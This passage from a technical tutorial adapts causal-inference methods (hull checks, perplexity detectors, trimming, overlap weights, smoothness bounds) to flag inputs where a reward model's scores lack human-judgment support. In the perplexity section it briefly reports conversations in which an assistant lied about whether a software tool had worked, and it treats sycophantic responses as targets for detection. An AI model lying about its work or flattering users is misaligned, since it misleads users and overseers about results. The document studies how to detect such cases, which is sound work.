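King and Zeng call predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation. Constructing the hull is impractical, since the number of its faces can grow like n^(k/2) for n points and k features, or about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 points and 10 features. They avoid this by using linear programming to check only whether suitable γᵢ exist, which takes seconds. They applied the test to 5,814 observations of countries, hypothetically switching each democracy to an autocracy and each autocracy to a democracy. Only 28.4% of these scenarios were inside the hull, although researchers had often used such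 data to study the effects of democracy.

The test misses empty spaces inside the hull. If people judged only responses of about 20 words and about 2,000 words, a 500-word response counts as inside, even though nobody judged anything like it. King and Zeng therefore recommend also checking the distance to actual data points. The test can also be too strict. In the flattery example, a difference of 0.001 in flattery is enough to fall outside the hull. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) showed in simulations that fewer points fall inside as the number of features grows, even when both groups have the same distribution.

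### Perplexity and trained detectors

A language model can also measure how unusual a text is. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict entire safe conversations, including the user's messages, and then calculated its perplexity on new ones. For a reward model, the developer would fine-tune on the judged prompts and responses. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token given the preceding tokens))

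A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4 equally likely tokens. The method requires one fine-tuning run, followed by one pass through the language model for each text.

Perplexity can miss a short unusual passage in a long text. Suppose a 500-token response contains 490 tokens with a probability of 0.25 and 10 with a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is 4.5, compared with 4.0 if all the tokens had a probability of 0.25. A harmless response in a slightly unusual style, with a probability of 0.2 for every token, has a perplexity of 5.0, so it scores as less familiar. Feng and colleagues saw this problem in conversations where an assistant lied about whether a software tool had worked, since only a few tokens were unusual. Sycophantic responses were easier to detect because their language was flattering throughout. Reporting the highest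 perplexity of any 20-token stretch would make short unusual passages easier to detect, but it would also flag rare names and quotations more often.

A different approach is to train a detector on artificial examples of unfamiliar text. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, had a language model write these examples. For texts from the same domain as the familiar data, they put familiar examples in the prompt. For texts from other domains, such as mathematics or code, they first generated a few seed examples and then used those to prompt for more. They filtered out invalid, repetitive, very long and very short results. One version of their detector adds a second head to an existing model:

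P(unfamiliar) = σ(v·φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the model's embedding of the input. Training changes only the weights v, so the reward model's scores stay the same. Training needs only a small amount of familiar data, which can differ from the reward model's own training data, so the method suits reward models whose developers have not published that data. Most of the work is in generating the examples.

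Like the reward model, the detector has to extrapolate. If the artificial examples are all about mathematics and code, training finds a direction that separates them from ordinary conversation. A flattering conversational answer may then fall on the familiar side, because none of the examples involved flattery. Texts close to the familiar data are harder to detect in general, and in tests on harmful content Abbas and colleagues had much less success with them than with mathematics and code. A developer who has a sample of real target inputs should therefore train the detector on it rather than on a language model's examples of what might be missing.

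### Setting the thresholds

Most of these scores have no natural cutoff. Feng and colleagues set theirs so that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations scored above it. For a reward model, a developer can do the same in four steps:

1. Set aside some judged data before calculating H, μ and S or fine-tuning the language model. As in the classifier test, keep pairs with the same prompt together.
2. Score the held-out data.
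3. Set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the held-out inputs exceed.
4. Flag new inputs that score above it.

Holding data out matters because an input looks more familiar if H includes it. With λ = 1, if the only judged pair differs by 1 in flattery and nothing else, its leverage is 0.71 if H includes it and 1 if not. The held-out sample also has to be large enough. Feng and colleagues used 2,160 conversations, so about 22 were above the threshold, and the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.4%. With 200 conversations, the threshold would depend on the two or three highest-scoring ones.

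This procedure controls how often the detector flags inputs like the judged ones, but it does not measure how many unsupported inputs the detector catches.

Prompts and responses need separate thresholds because their scores have different ranges. Prompts tend to score higher, since users make typing errors and paste in odd material. Suppose 1% of held-out prompts have a perplexity above 40, while 1% of held-out responses are above 8. If the developer pools equal numbers of both and sets one threshold to flag 1% of the pool, it might be 30, which flags 2% of prompts and no responses. A response with a perplexity of 12 would then pass, although it is more unusual than 99% of judged responses. To score the response separately, the developer averages over only the response's tokens but keeps the prompt in the language model's context.

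Separate thresholds also let a developer tell what kind of data is missing. If the prompt is unusual, the developer needs prompts from new users or topics. If the prompt is familiar but the response is unusual, the developer needs judgments of the newer policy's responses. The pair's leverage also needs its own threshold, because two familiar responses can differ in a way that nobody has compared. Three thresholds that each flag 1% of judged inputs can together flag up to 3%, so a developer who wants to flag at most 1% overall should set each at about 0.33%.

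### Covered and clear, covered and contested, or not covered

Feng and colleagues combine a guard model's score with a distance by adding them:

combined score = guard score + c × distance

The value of c is set as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar unsafe conversations the system catches at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding the two signals makes sense for a safety monitor, because either one is a reason to block or review a conversation. For a reward model, adding a distance to the model's uncertainty about the preference would hide which of the two is high. A pair with an uncertainty of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 has the same total as one with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a distance of 0.9, but the first is probably contested and the second may be unsupported.

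It is better to check coverage first and look at the predicted preference only if the input passes:

| Coverage check | Predicted share preferring the first response | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All scores below their thresholds | Below 40% or above 60% | Covered and clear |
| All scores below their thresholds | 40% to 60% | Covered and contested |
| Any score above its threshold | Any | Not covered |

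The limits of 40% and 60% are a choice, and correspond to reward differences of about −0.4 and 0.4. In the flattery example, held-out pairs of the same design as the judged ones all have a leverage of 0.045, so a threshold of 0.05 would be suitable. With that threshold, the pair that differs by 1 in accuracy is covered and clear, and the pair in which accuracy and length cancel is covered and contested. Neither of the pairs that differ in flattery is covered, whether the predicted share is 88% or 50%.

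The developer still needs to check a result of "covered and contested" against people's verdicts, because a predicted share near 50% can also mean that the reward model has failed to learn a preference that people share. The developer can look up the most similar judged pairs and count their verdicts. If 90 out of 100 people preferred the more accurate response in those pairs, the input is not contested, and the reward model needs better training or better features.

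## Limiting conclusions to the region that judgments cover

When a coverage check flags an input, the simplest response is to draw no conclusion about it. Statisticians call this trimming when they drop units with poor overlap and estimate a treatment effect only for the rest. For a reward model, trimming means using the scores on covered inputs and abstaining on the others.

### The variance that trimming removes

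Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, replaced the ad hoc trimming rules of earlier studies with a rule that minimizes variance. Suppose n people share the same characteristics and each receives a treatment with probability e. About ne of them receive it and n(1 − e) do not. If outcomes have variance σ² in both groups, the difference between the two average outcomes has variance

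σ²/(ne) + σ²/(n(1 − e)) = k × σ²/n, where k = 1/(e(1 − e))

The factor k is 4 when e = 0.5, 11 when e = 0.1 and 101 when e = 0.01. Averaging the effect over N people with different values of e gives a variance of σ² × (sum of everyone's k)/N². Dropping people with a large k reduces the sum, but it also reduces N.

An earlier version of the paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006), derives the best compromise in two steps. If the sample keeps someone with a large k and drops someone with a smaller one, swapping them lowers the variance, so the best sample keeps everyone whose k is below some limit. To find the limit, consider adding one more person. This raises the sum by a fraction k/(sum) and raises N² by a fraction of about 2/N, so the variance falls only if k is less than twice the average k of the people already kept. The best cut-off α therefore satisfies

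1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × (average of 1/(e(1 − e)) among people with e between α and 1 − α)

For example, take 10,000 people, of whom 8,000 have e = 0.5, 1,500 have e = 0.2 and 500 have e = 0.01.

| People kept | Average k | Variance relative to keeping everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9.2 | 100% |
| 9,500 with e of 0.2 or 0.5 | 4.4 | 50% |
| 8,000 with e = 0.5 | 4.0 | 54% |

Dropping the 500 people with e = 0.01 halves the variance, because only about five of them received the treatment, but dropping the next 1,500 makes the estimate worse. The best cut-off for e here is about 0.13.

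Crump and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, dropping everyone whose propensity score is below 0.1 or above 0.9. For the distributions they tried, this gave a variance at most 4% above the minimum. In the job-training data with the second comparison survey, which Lei and colleagues also used, the best cut-off was 0.066. It removed 2,363 of the 2,675 people and, by Crump and colleagues' calculation, reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000.

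The rule uses only the propensity scores, so researchers can fix the sample before they look at any outcomes. This prevents them from choosing a cut-off that gives the result they want. Crump and colleagues also advise reporting the estimate for the trimmed sample alongside the estimate for the whole population.

### Overlap weights

A fixed cut-off treats people just inside and just outside it very differently. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, propose reducing people's influence gradually instead. They weight each treated person by 1 − e and each untreated person by e, where e is the person's propensity score. Both groups then represent a population in which people count in proportion to e(1 − e), which is 0.25 at e = 0.5 but only 0.01 at e = 0.01. This population consists mainly of people who could plausibly have ended up in either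 group, such as patients on whose treatment doctors disagree.

If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, overlap weights give the lowest variance of any weights that balance the two groups, at least in large samples. In the example above, the variance is 48% of the original, slightly below the 50% from trimming. The advantage can be much larger when one group greatly outnumbers the other, because most propensity scores are then close to 0 or 1. In one calculation by Li and colleagues with a ratio of 20 to 1, trimming to propensity scores from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a higher variance than not trimming, and about three times the variance of overlap weights.

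Li and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the cut-off. They compared health spending by white and Hispanic Americans with similar characteristics:

| Propensity scores kept | Estimated difference in yearly spending |
|---|---|
| All | $512 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | $446 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | $1,247 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | $1,166 |

Overlap weights gave $1,292 and required no cut-off.

For reward models, fading works well for averages, such as a new policy's overall win rate. If the judged and target samples are the same size, a target pair gets the weight 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability that the pair comes from the target inputs. The weight is 0.5 where the ratio of target to judged density is 1, 0.1 where it is 9, and zero outside the support of the judged inputs. Fading is less useful when the reward model is used to choose between two responses. Multiplying an unfounded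 reward difference by 0.1 implies that people are nearly indifferent, which is just as unfounded.

### A one-sided limit for reward models

For a reward model, researchers need to drop only one extreme, because extra judged data are harmless. The matching case in causal inference is estimating the average effect on people who received the treatment. D'Amour and colleagues note that this requires overlap on one side only. Crump and colleagues derive a one-sided rule for this case, which drops people with a high propensity score and keeps those with a low one.

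If target inputs take the place of treated people, the equivalent is an upper limit on the density ratio. The limit should apply to the ratio rather than to p, because p also depends on the sample sizes.

Even the density ratio doesn't account for how many judgments there are. In the earlier example with a million judged pairs, programming had a density ratio of 100, so a limit of 10 would make the reward model abstain on every target input, although people had judged 10,000 programming pairs. For decisions about single inputs, a limit on leverage or distance is usually better. Leverage in particular falls as people judge more pairs of the relevant kind.

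### What happens when the reward model abstains

The reward model returns the reward difference for a covered pair. For any other pair, it should return a "not covered" marker, along with the check that failed and the most similar judged pairs. Neither zero nor a very low score would work well as the marker, because other software would treat zero as a tie and a very low score as strong disapproval.

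The marker has to belong to a pair of responses rather than to a single response. Suppose the threshold for leverage is 0.05, and the comparisons of response A with B and of B with C each have a leverage of 0.04. Leverage is the square root of dᵀH⁻¹d, which obeys the triangle inequality, so the comparison of A with C can have a leverage of up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The model may therefore have to abstain on that comparison even though it can make the other two.

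If the system is choosing among several candidate responses, the developer can make the original policy's response the default and replace it with a candidate only if human judgments cover the comparison between the two. This is reasonable when the prompt is familiar and only the candidates are unusual. If the prompt is unfamiliar, the default may be just as bad as the other responses, so a person should decide if a mistake would do serious harm.

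The person judging a response needs the relevant knowledge. For example, annotators who read only English would give uninformative verdicts on Swahili responses. A second AI judge can't replace that person, since it may share the reward model's errors.

Human review can also be expensive. If the model abstains on 30% of 10,000 comparisons a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours of work a day. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which cases people will review and what the system will do with the rest.

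### Trimming changes the question

D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming generally changes the quantity a study estimates, unless a further assumption links the remaining group to the original one. One such assumption is that the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

Suppose a developer uses a reward model to compare a new policy with an old one on 1,000 prompts. The coverage check removes 300 comparisons, and the new policy wins 490 of the other 700, or 70%. A report that the new policy wins 70% of all comparisons would be accurate only if the policy also won 70% of the removed 300. The developer should instead report that it wins 70% of the covered comparisons, which make up 70% of the total. Even if the reward model is right about every covered comparison, the new policy's overall win rate could be anywhere from 49% to 79%.

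The report should also describe what the check removed. For instance, of the 300 removed comparisons, 180 might be in languages the annotators didn't read, 90 about medication, and 30 between a flattering response and a plain one. A reader who plans to use the policy in a hospital would then know that the 70% does not apply to many of the hospital's questions.

Trimming can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose further training changes 100 of the 210 losing responses so much that they are no longer covered, and nothing else changes. The new policy wins 490 of 600 covered comparisons, or 82%, although nobody has shown that any response improved. To compare two versions of a policy fairly, the developer should use only prompts where both versions' comparisons are covered, and report how many comparisons trimming removed for each version. It also helps to choose the cut-off before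 calculating any win rates and to show the results for a stricter and a looser cut-off.

### Describing the covered region in short rules

A limit on leverage or on a density ratio does not tell a reader which inputs are covered. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, present an algorithm called OverRule that describes the region in short logical rules. It works in three steps:

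1. Find rules that contain nearly all of the data, say 98%, but as little empty space as possible. The algorithm estimates the space from artificial points scattered evenly over all possible feature values.
2. Within that region, estimate the propensity scores and label each point according to whether overlap is adequate.
3. Find short rules that reproduce those labels.

The first step is necessary because a propensity score can be moderate at a point unlike any of the data. Oberst and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of two iris species. An older method without this step placed several flowers of a third species in the region where the two overlap, although the data included no flowers like them. A classifier that compares judged and target inputs can make the same mistake on a text unlike either.

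A developer can adapt the first step to reward models by applying it only to the judged pairs. In the earlier example, people judged English programming, English medicine and Spanish programming, but not Spanish medicine. The rule "English or programming" contains all the judged pairs and excludes the missing combination. OverRule minimizes a score, which is the share of the space that a rule covers plus a penalty for each clause and each condition. With penalties of 0.01, this rule scores 0.75 + 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.79, which is below the score of 1 for declaring everything covered. With penalties of 0.1, it would score 1.15, so the algorithm would declare everything covered and miss the gap.

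Small penalties can also hide gaps. If a missing combination involves four yes-or-no features, excluding it removes only 1/16 of the space, or 0.0625. A rule of the same form would need four clauses with one condition each. Even with penalties of 0.01, that adds 0.08, which is more than the exclusion removes. In a medical application, Oberst and colleagues found that the rules from the first step mainly excluded features that were rare on their own, not missing combinations of common ones.

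That application concerned patients who could plausibly receive either a high or a low dose of opioids after surgery. The rules covered 27% of patients. Two surgeons and a medical student found them easy to interpret and mostly as expected, but they questioned a rule that divided heart patients by whether they had also had urinary surgery. Hospitals billed catheters as urinary procedures, which partly explained the rule. Experts reviewing rules for a reward model could similarly notice that a feature such as "medical topic" was detecting something else.

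Readable rules can be less accurate than the model they summarize. On the job-training data, a logistic regression identified the overlap region with a balanced accuracy of 96%, the average of its accuracy inside and outside the region. OverRule's rules summarizing that regression reached 88%. It therefore makes sense to use the rules to explain and check the covered region, but to use the original model's scores to decide when to abstain.

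### Limits of the variance rule

Crump and colleagues chose their cut-off to make the estimate more precise. They assume that everyone has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Including the people they drop would make the estimate noisier, but it could still be unbiased given the propensity scores. For a reward model, the main danger is instead an unsupported input, where the score may be wrong by any amount.

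The best cut-off also does not depend on sample size. With a million people instead of 10,000, the group with e = 0.01 would include about 500 treated people, enough for a useful estimate of the effect on that group. The rule would still drop the group because including it makes the overall average less precise.

Minimizing variance can exclude much of what a developer wants to know about. In the earlier calculation of effective sample size, 100 heavily weighted pairs represented about half of the target inputs and reduced the effective sample size from 10,000 to 392. Dropping those pairs raises it to 9,900, so a rule that minimizes variance would drop them. The resulting estimate would be very precise, but it would cover only the other half of the target inputs.

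There is therefore no particular reason to use the range from 0.1 to 0.9 for reward models, and the cost of a mistake is a better starting point. If a human review costs $2 and a wrong choice about a medication dose costs $1,000 on average, relying on the reward model is worthwhile only if it is wrong less than 0.2% of the time. For a restaurant recommendation, where a wrong choice might cost $5, the limit is 40%. Because the error rate on uncovered inputs is unknown, the developer should abstain much more readily on questions about doses than about restaurants.

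Rare, high-stakes inputs are among the most likely to lack coverage. Suppose 100 of 10,000 target comparisons concern medication doses and the coverage check removes all of them. If a mistake about a dose is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, a win rate on the remaining 99% of comparisons leaves out about half of the potential harm.

Crump and colleagues suggest that their approach suits studies of whether a drug harms at least some group of patients. Finding harm among the patients kept in the analysis is enough to show that it does. But if those patients are unharmed, the drug may still harm the ones the researchers dropped. Likewise, a developer who finds no dangerous responses among covered comparisons still needs qualified people to examine the uncovered questions about doses, however few there are.

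## Bounding the reward where no judgments exist

Trimming gives no answer for the comparisons it removes. A developer who needs one can use the judged data and a stated assumption to calculate a range for the missing preferences. Statisticians call this partial identification. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) describes such a range as the correct form of an answer where support is missing, not as a sign that the method is too weak. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but the judged data cannot show whether an assumption holds for inputs that nobody judged.

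### Bounds from the range of the outcome

*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) derives bounds that assume only the range of the outcome, such as 0% to 100% for a win rate. The range of 49% to 79% in the earlier comparison of two policies is a bound of this kind. The 70% win rate on the covered 70% of comparisons contributes 49 percentage points, and the uncovered 30% add between 0 and 30.

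This range is as wide as the uncovered share, so more labels on covered kinds of comparison do not narrow it. It can still be narrow enough to settle a question. If the covered share rose from 70% to 72% with the same win rate, the lower limit would be 50.4%, so the new policy would win more than half of all comparisons even in the worst case.

Manski's bounds are less useful for treatment effects. We observe only one of each person's two potential outcomes, so if outcomes range from 0 to 1, the bounds on the average effect are always 1 apart and include zero. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) gets narrower bounds by assuming unconfoundedness, so that worst-case values are needed only for people without overlap.

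Suppose 10% of patients always receive a drug, and 80% of them recover. Among the other patients, 70% recover with the drug and 40% without it. If everyone took the drug, 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71% would recover. If nobody took it, 0.9 × 40% = 36% would recover, plus between 0 and 10 percentage points from the patients who always receive it, because their outcomes without the drug are never observed. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 25 to 35 percentage points.

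Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst use worst-case values for people whose propensity scores are merely close to 0 or 1. This widens the bounds but reduces the sampling error, so an intermediate cut-off is best. Their method adjusts the confidence intervals for a set of cut-offs at once, so the analyst can report the narrowest interval. A developer could similarly try several thresholds for leverage, but choosing the narrowest interval without such an adjustment would overstate certainty.

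These bounds are useful only for averages. For a single uncovered pair, the range is 0% to 100%, which doesn't help in choosing between the two responses.

### Adding an assumption of smoothness

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study how to estimate the value of a new decision rule from data collected under an old one. For example, a website may want to know how many clicks a new rule for choosing articles would get, even though the old rule never showed some articles to some visitors. They narrow the range of possible values by assuming that similar inputs have similar average outcomes.

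They first split the new rule's value into two parts. The covered part comes from choices that the old rule sometimes made, and they estimate it by weighting each observed outcome by the new rule's probability of that choice divided by the old rule's. The uncovered part comes from choices that the old rule never made. To bound it, they assume that the average outcome μ(x) for inputs with features x is Lipschitz, which means that it has a maximum slope L:

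|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance between inputs. The assumption concerns averages only, so two nearly identical visitors can still behave differently.

The lower bound is the solution of a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every input i gets a value tᵢ. The program makes the weighted average of tᵢ over the uncovered inputs as small as possible, where the weights are the new rule's probabilities, subject to two conditions:

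- tᵢ equals the estimate μ̂(xᵢ) for every covered input
- |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of inputs

Making the average as large as possible gives the upper bound.

Linear programs usually need a numerical solver, but this one has a simple formula. The lowest value for an uncovered input i is

tᵢ = max over covered inputs j of [μ̂(xⱼ) − L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

The formula works because uncovered inputs never tighten each other's bounds. Suppose L = 1 and a covered input has an average outcome of 0.8. Uncovered input A is 0.3 away from it, uncovered input B is 0.4 away, and A and B are 0.2 apart. The covered input gives lower limits of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. A's limit would only require B to be at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is weaker than the 0.4 B already has. By the triangle inequality, the distance to B through A is never shorter than the direct distance, so a limit derived through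 A is never tighter. All uncovered inputs can therefore take their lowest values at once. For n inputs, the formula takes on the order of n² steps, while a general solver could need n⁵.

The program has a solution only if the limit L holds for the estimates on covered inputs. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend smooth models over decision trees, whose predictions change abruptly. If the outcome also has a known range, the formula still holds once any value outside that range is replaced by the nearest endpoint.

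As the data grow, the estimated bounds converge to the sharp bounds, which are the tightest that the assumption allows even with unlimited data of the same kind. Convergence is slow and requires accurate estimates throughout the covered region. With d features, the mean squared error of a bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Halving this error takes about 4 times as much data with 2 features and 32 times as much with 8.

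### Results on yeast proteins and news articles

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds in two semi-synthetic studies, which use real data but simulate the decision rules. The first used 1,299 records of yeast proteins with 8 features, each between 0 and 1, and 4 possible classes. The new rule picked a class at random according to a fitted model's probabilities. The old rule did the same but never picked a class with a probability below 5%. A correct class counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The table shows how often the interval contained the new rule's true value, allowing a margin of 0.01:

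| L | 1,000 observations | 5,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The collapse for L = 1 and L = 2 occurred because the fitted model was steeper than L, so the linear program had no solution. With L = 2, the program had a solution in 99.5% of samples at 5,000 observations but only 10.6% at 10,000. A value of L can therefore look acceptable until there is enough data to reject it. In small samples, even the bounds without a slope limit often missed the true value, because the covered part also has sampling error.

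In a separate test with L = 1 and simplified features, an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, designed for choosing a rule rather than evaluating one, gave intervals 43% to 58% wider.

The second study used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose articles at random. Khan and colleagues kept 10,086 of the 16,628 visits to imitate an old rule that showed only the more promising articles to visitors with a low value of one feature. They then evaluated four new rules that restricted fewer visitors. Depending on the new rule, between 4.3% and 16.8% of the visits lacked overlap, meaning that the new rule could choose articles the old rule would never have shown.

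With L = 1, the smoothness intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than bounds that used only the range of the outcome. The fitted model on its own overestimated the new rules' click rates. For larger values of L, the smoothness intervals consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the random data, and the smoothness intervals were wider for rules where the fitted model had larger errors.

### Bounds on a reward difference

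The reward learned from comparisons is only partially identified, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls this the primary obstacle to using learned rewards for other tasks. The formula of Khan and colleagues carries over to the reward difference between two responses. If judged pair j has an estimated reward difference Δⱼ and lies at distance dⱼ from the new pair, then

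lower bound = max over j of (Δⱼ − L × dⱼ)

upper bound = min over j of (Δⱼ + L × dⱼ)

The sigmoid function σ converts both limits into preference probabilities. Suppose L = 2 and the only judged pair nearby has a reward difference, or log-odds, of 1, so that 73% of people prefer its first response:

| Distance | Reward difference | Share preferring the first response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
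| 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 55% to 86% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 50% to 88% |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 27% to 95% |
| 2 | −3 to 5 | 5% to 99% |

The bounds show which response most people prefer up to a distance of 1/L = 0.5, but they rule out almost nothing at a distance of 2.

A second judged pair can narrow the range even if it is further away. Suppose it has a reward difference of −0.5 and lies 0.6 from the new pair and 0.9 from the first judged pair. It limits the new pair's difference to between −1.7 and 0.7. Adding the first pair's limits at distance 0.4 narrows this to between 0.2 and 0.7, or 55% to 67%. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* that the nearest covered point gives the narrowest range of any single point, but combining all points can narrow it further. They still use one point for each uncovered input because confidence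 intervals are then easier to construct.

Even without human judgments, we also know that the reward difference between two responses with the same features is zero. Under the smoothness assumption, responses that are 0.03 apart can therefore differ in reward by at most 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so the probability of preferring either one is between 48.5% and 51.5%. This bound applies to small changes in any direction, even if the responses differ only in flattery, which nobody has judged.

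To bound the overall win rate, the developer bounds the rate for each uncovered pair and averages over all comparisons. Suppose an average of 70% of people prefer the new policy's response on the 700 covered comparisons. Of the 300 uncovered comparisons, 100 have the table's bounds for distance 0.4 and 200 have its bounds for distance 2. The lower limit is then (490 + 55 + 9) / 1,000 ≈ 55%, and the upper limit is (490 + 86 + 199) / 1,000 ≈ 77%. Because the lower limit is above 50%, these bounds establish that the new policy is better than the old one, which the earlier bounds of 49% to 79% left open.

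The estimates Δⱼ have to come from a smooth fitted model, not from separate counts for each pair. Suppose 1,000 judged pairs all have a true difference of 1 and lie 0.4 from the new pair, and each separate estimate has a standard error of 0.5. By chance, the largest estimate would be about 2.6 and the smallest about −0.6. With L = 2, the lower bound would be 1.8 and the upper bound 0.2, so no value could satisfy both.

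Even with a smooth model, the bounds must allow for sampling error, and Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work. *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (2017) constructs intervals that allow for the largest possible bias for a given L. In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) found such intervals too wide when applied to a whole dataset, so they use these intervals only where overlap fails and add an ordinary confidence interval for the rest of the data.

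### Choosing L

The steepest slope between judged pairs is a lower limit for L, although it depends on the fitted model. For example, if two judged pairs are 0.5 apart and their reward differences are 1 and −1, the slope between them is 4, which rules out L = 2. But we can't tell from the judged data whether L is large enough, because preferences may change faster where nobody has judged them.

Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value of L in advance. They suggest deciding what a rule must achieve and then finding how much smoothness is needed to conclude that it does. In the Yahoo study, one of the new rules had a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L was no more than 0.5. For the judged pair with a difference of 1, a developer can conclude that most people prefer the first response at distance 0.4 if L is below 1/0.4 = 2.5. The developer can then discuss whether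 a slope of 2.5 is plausible, which is easier than defending a single value.

Slopes within the covered region can help in choosing L. Ma and colleagues calculate the slopes from each covered point to all the others, take a high percentile for each point, and use the largest result as L. In one of their simulations, the 80th percentile gave L = 5 and the 95th gave L = 14. At L = 5, the interval for the effect among people without overlap was almost entirely above zero, but the interval reliably covered the true effect only at the larger values of L. A developer who reported only the L = 5 interval would therefore have sounded far too sure.

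A pesticide study by Koo and colleagues shows how such an analysis can change a conclusion. They measured exposure to seven classes of pesticide among 259 women in California and asked how reducing it would affect the risk of high blood pressure. Exposures to five of the classes were strongly correlated, so reducing only one of the five, neonicotinoids, produced combinations that hardly occurred in the data. With a 20% reduction, nearly half the combinations were outside the covered region. A standard method found a lower risk for all reductions of 8% or more. Koo and colleagues set L to 0.15, in line with the slopes inside the data, and their interval for the change in risk included zero for every reduction of 12% or more. When they reduced all seven classes together, at least 97% of the combinations stayed inside the covered region and the two methods agreed.

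Koo and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the right L. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect 97% of the time when they used half that L and 93% of the time when they used a quarter of it, partly because the intervals are conservative by design. Trimmed intervals contained the true effect for the whole population much less often, 37% of the time with a sample of 500 and only 5% with a sample of 5,000, because larger samples narrowed them around the effect for a different group.

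### Choosing the distance

The meaning of L depends on how distance is measured, and a poor choice of distance can hide a strong assumption. In the flattery example, the fitted weights are 3 for accuracy and 1 for length, so with ordinary Euclidean distance the slope is at least √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. If a developer sets L = 3.2, slightly above this minimum, a linear reward can give flattery a weight of at most √(3.2² − 3² − 1²) = 0.49. The data contain no evidence that flattery matters so little, and the limit arises only because all three features share one L.

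Koo and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by setting a separate limit for each feature. The developer can keep the limits for accuracy and length close to the fitted weights and vary the limit for flattery. In the earlier choice between an accurate plain response and a less accurate flattering one, a flattery limit of 1 puts the share preferring the accurate response between 40% and 83%. A limit of 2 widens the range to between 20% and 93%.

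Features also need a common scale. Koo and colleagues divide each one by its standard deviation in the data, so that a distance of 1 is one standard deviation. But if no judged response flatters, the standard deviation of flattery is zero and the division fails, so the developer has to set the scale for flattery by hand.

Categories are even harder to handle, since there is no natural distance between English and Swahili or between cooking and medicine. Koo and colleagues assume smoothness only within each category, which gives no bounds for a category that nobody judged. Embeddings do provide distances between categories, but the developer would have to justify assuming that preferences change slowly with those distances. Khan and colleagues also warn that when there are very many features, most points are far apart, which makes the bounds loose.

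### Where human preferences jump

Small changes in a text can reverse its value. "Never mix bleach with ammonia" is good advice, but replacing "never" with "always" makes it dangerous. Suppose the two versions are 0.05 apart in an embedding and 95% of people prefer the safe one, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94. With L = 2, the bounds would allow a difference of at most 0.1, so the reward model could predict that at most 52.5% of people prefer the safe version.

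Allowing for this jump would require L = 2.94/0.05 ≈ 59. But with L = 59, a judged pair with a difference of 1 would give a range of 0.7% to 99.9% for any pair 0.1 away. A single sharp boundary can therefore make the bounds useless everywhere if one L applies to all inputs. If the judged data contain no such jump, the developer cannot tell from them that L = 2 is too small.

The change can also be in the prompt. A recipe for peanut cookies is a good answer until the user mentions a peanut allergy. Changing a number can have a similar effect, because a dose may be helpful up to a limit and harmful above it.

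Measuring distance in features that track what people care about works better. If one feature records whether a response gives dangerous instructions, the two sentences about bleach are far apart despite their nearly identical wording. The developer can treat such a feature as a category and avoid using judgments from one category to bound rewards in another. It also helps to use a larger L for medical questions than for restaurant recommendations, and Koo and colleagues let L vary between categories. Human review is safer than a smoothness bound for questions where one word can cause serious harm and nobody has listed the relevant features.

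Some jumps in reward occur only because reward is measured in log-odds. Moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement raises the reward difference by 2.3, although it changes the verdict of fewer than 1 person in 100. Developers can avoid these jumps by applying the smoothness limit to the preference probability itself. This is also closer to the setting of Khan and colleagues, who bound average outcomes.

### Monotonicity, linearity and slopes from the data

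Monotonicity is an assumption about the direction in which the reward changes, not how fast it changes. For example, a developer may assume that making a response more accurate never makes it less preferred, other things being equal. If people judged an accuracy advantage of 0.5 and the reward difference was 1.5, then an advantage of 0.9 must have a difference of at least 1.5, so at least 82% prefer the more accurate response. The assumption doesn't require L or a scale, but here it gives no upper limit on the reward difference. It is also wrong for features such as length, because people may dislike responses that are too short or too long.

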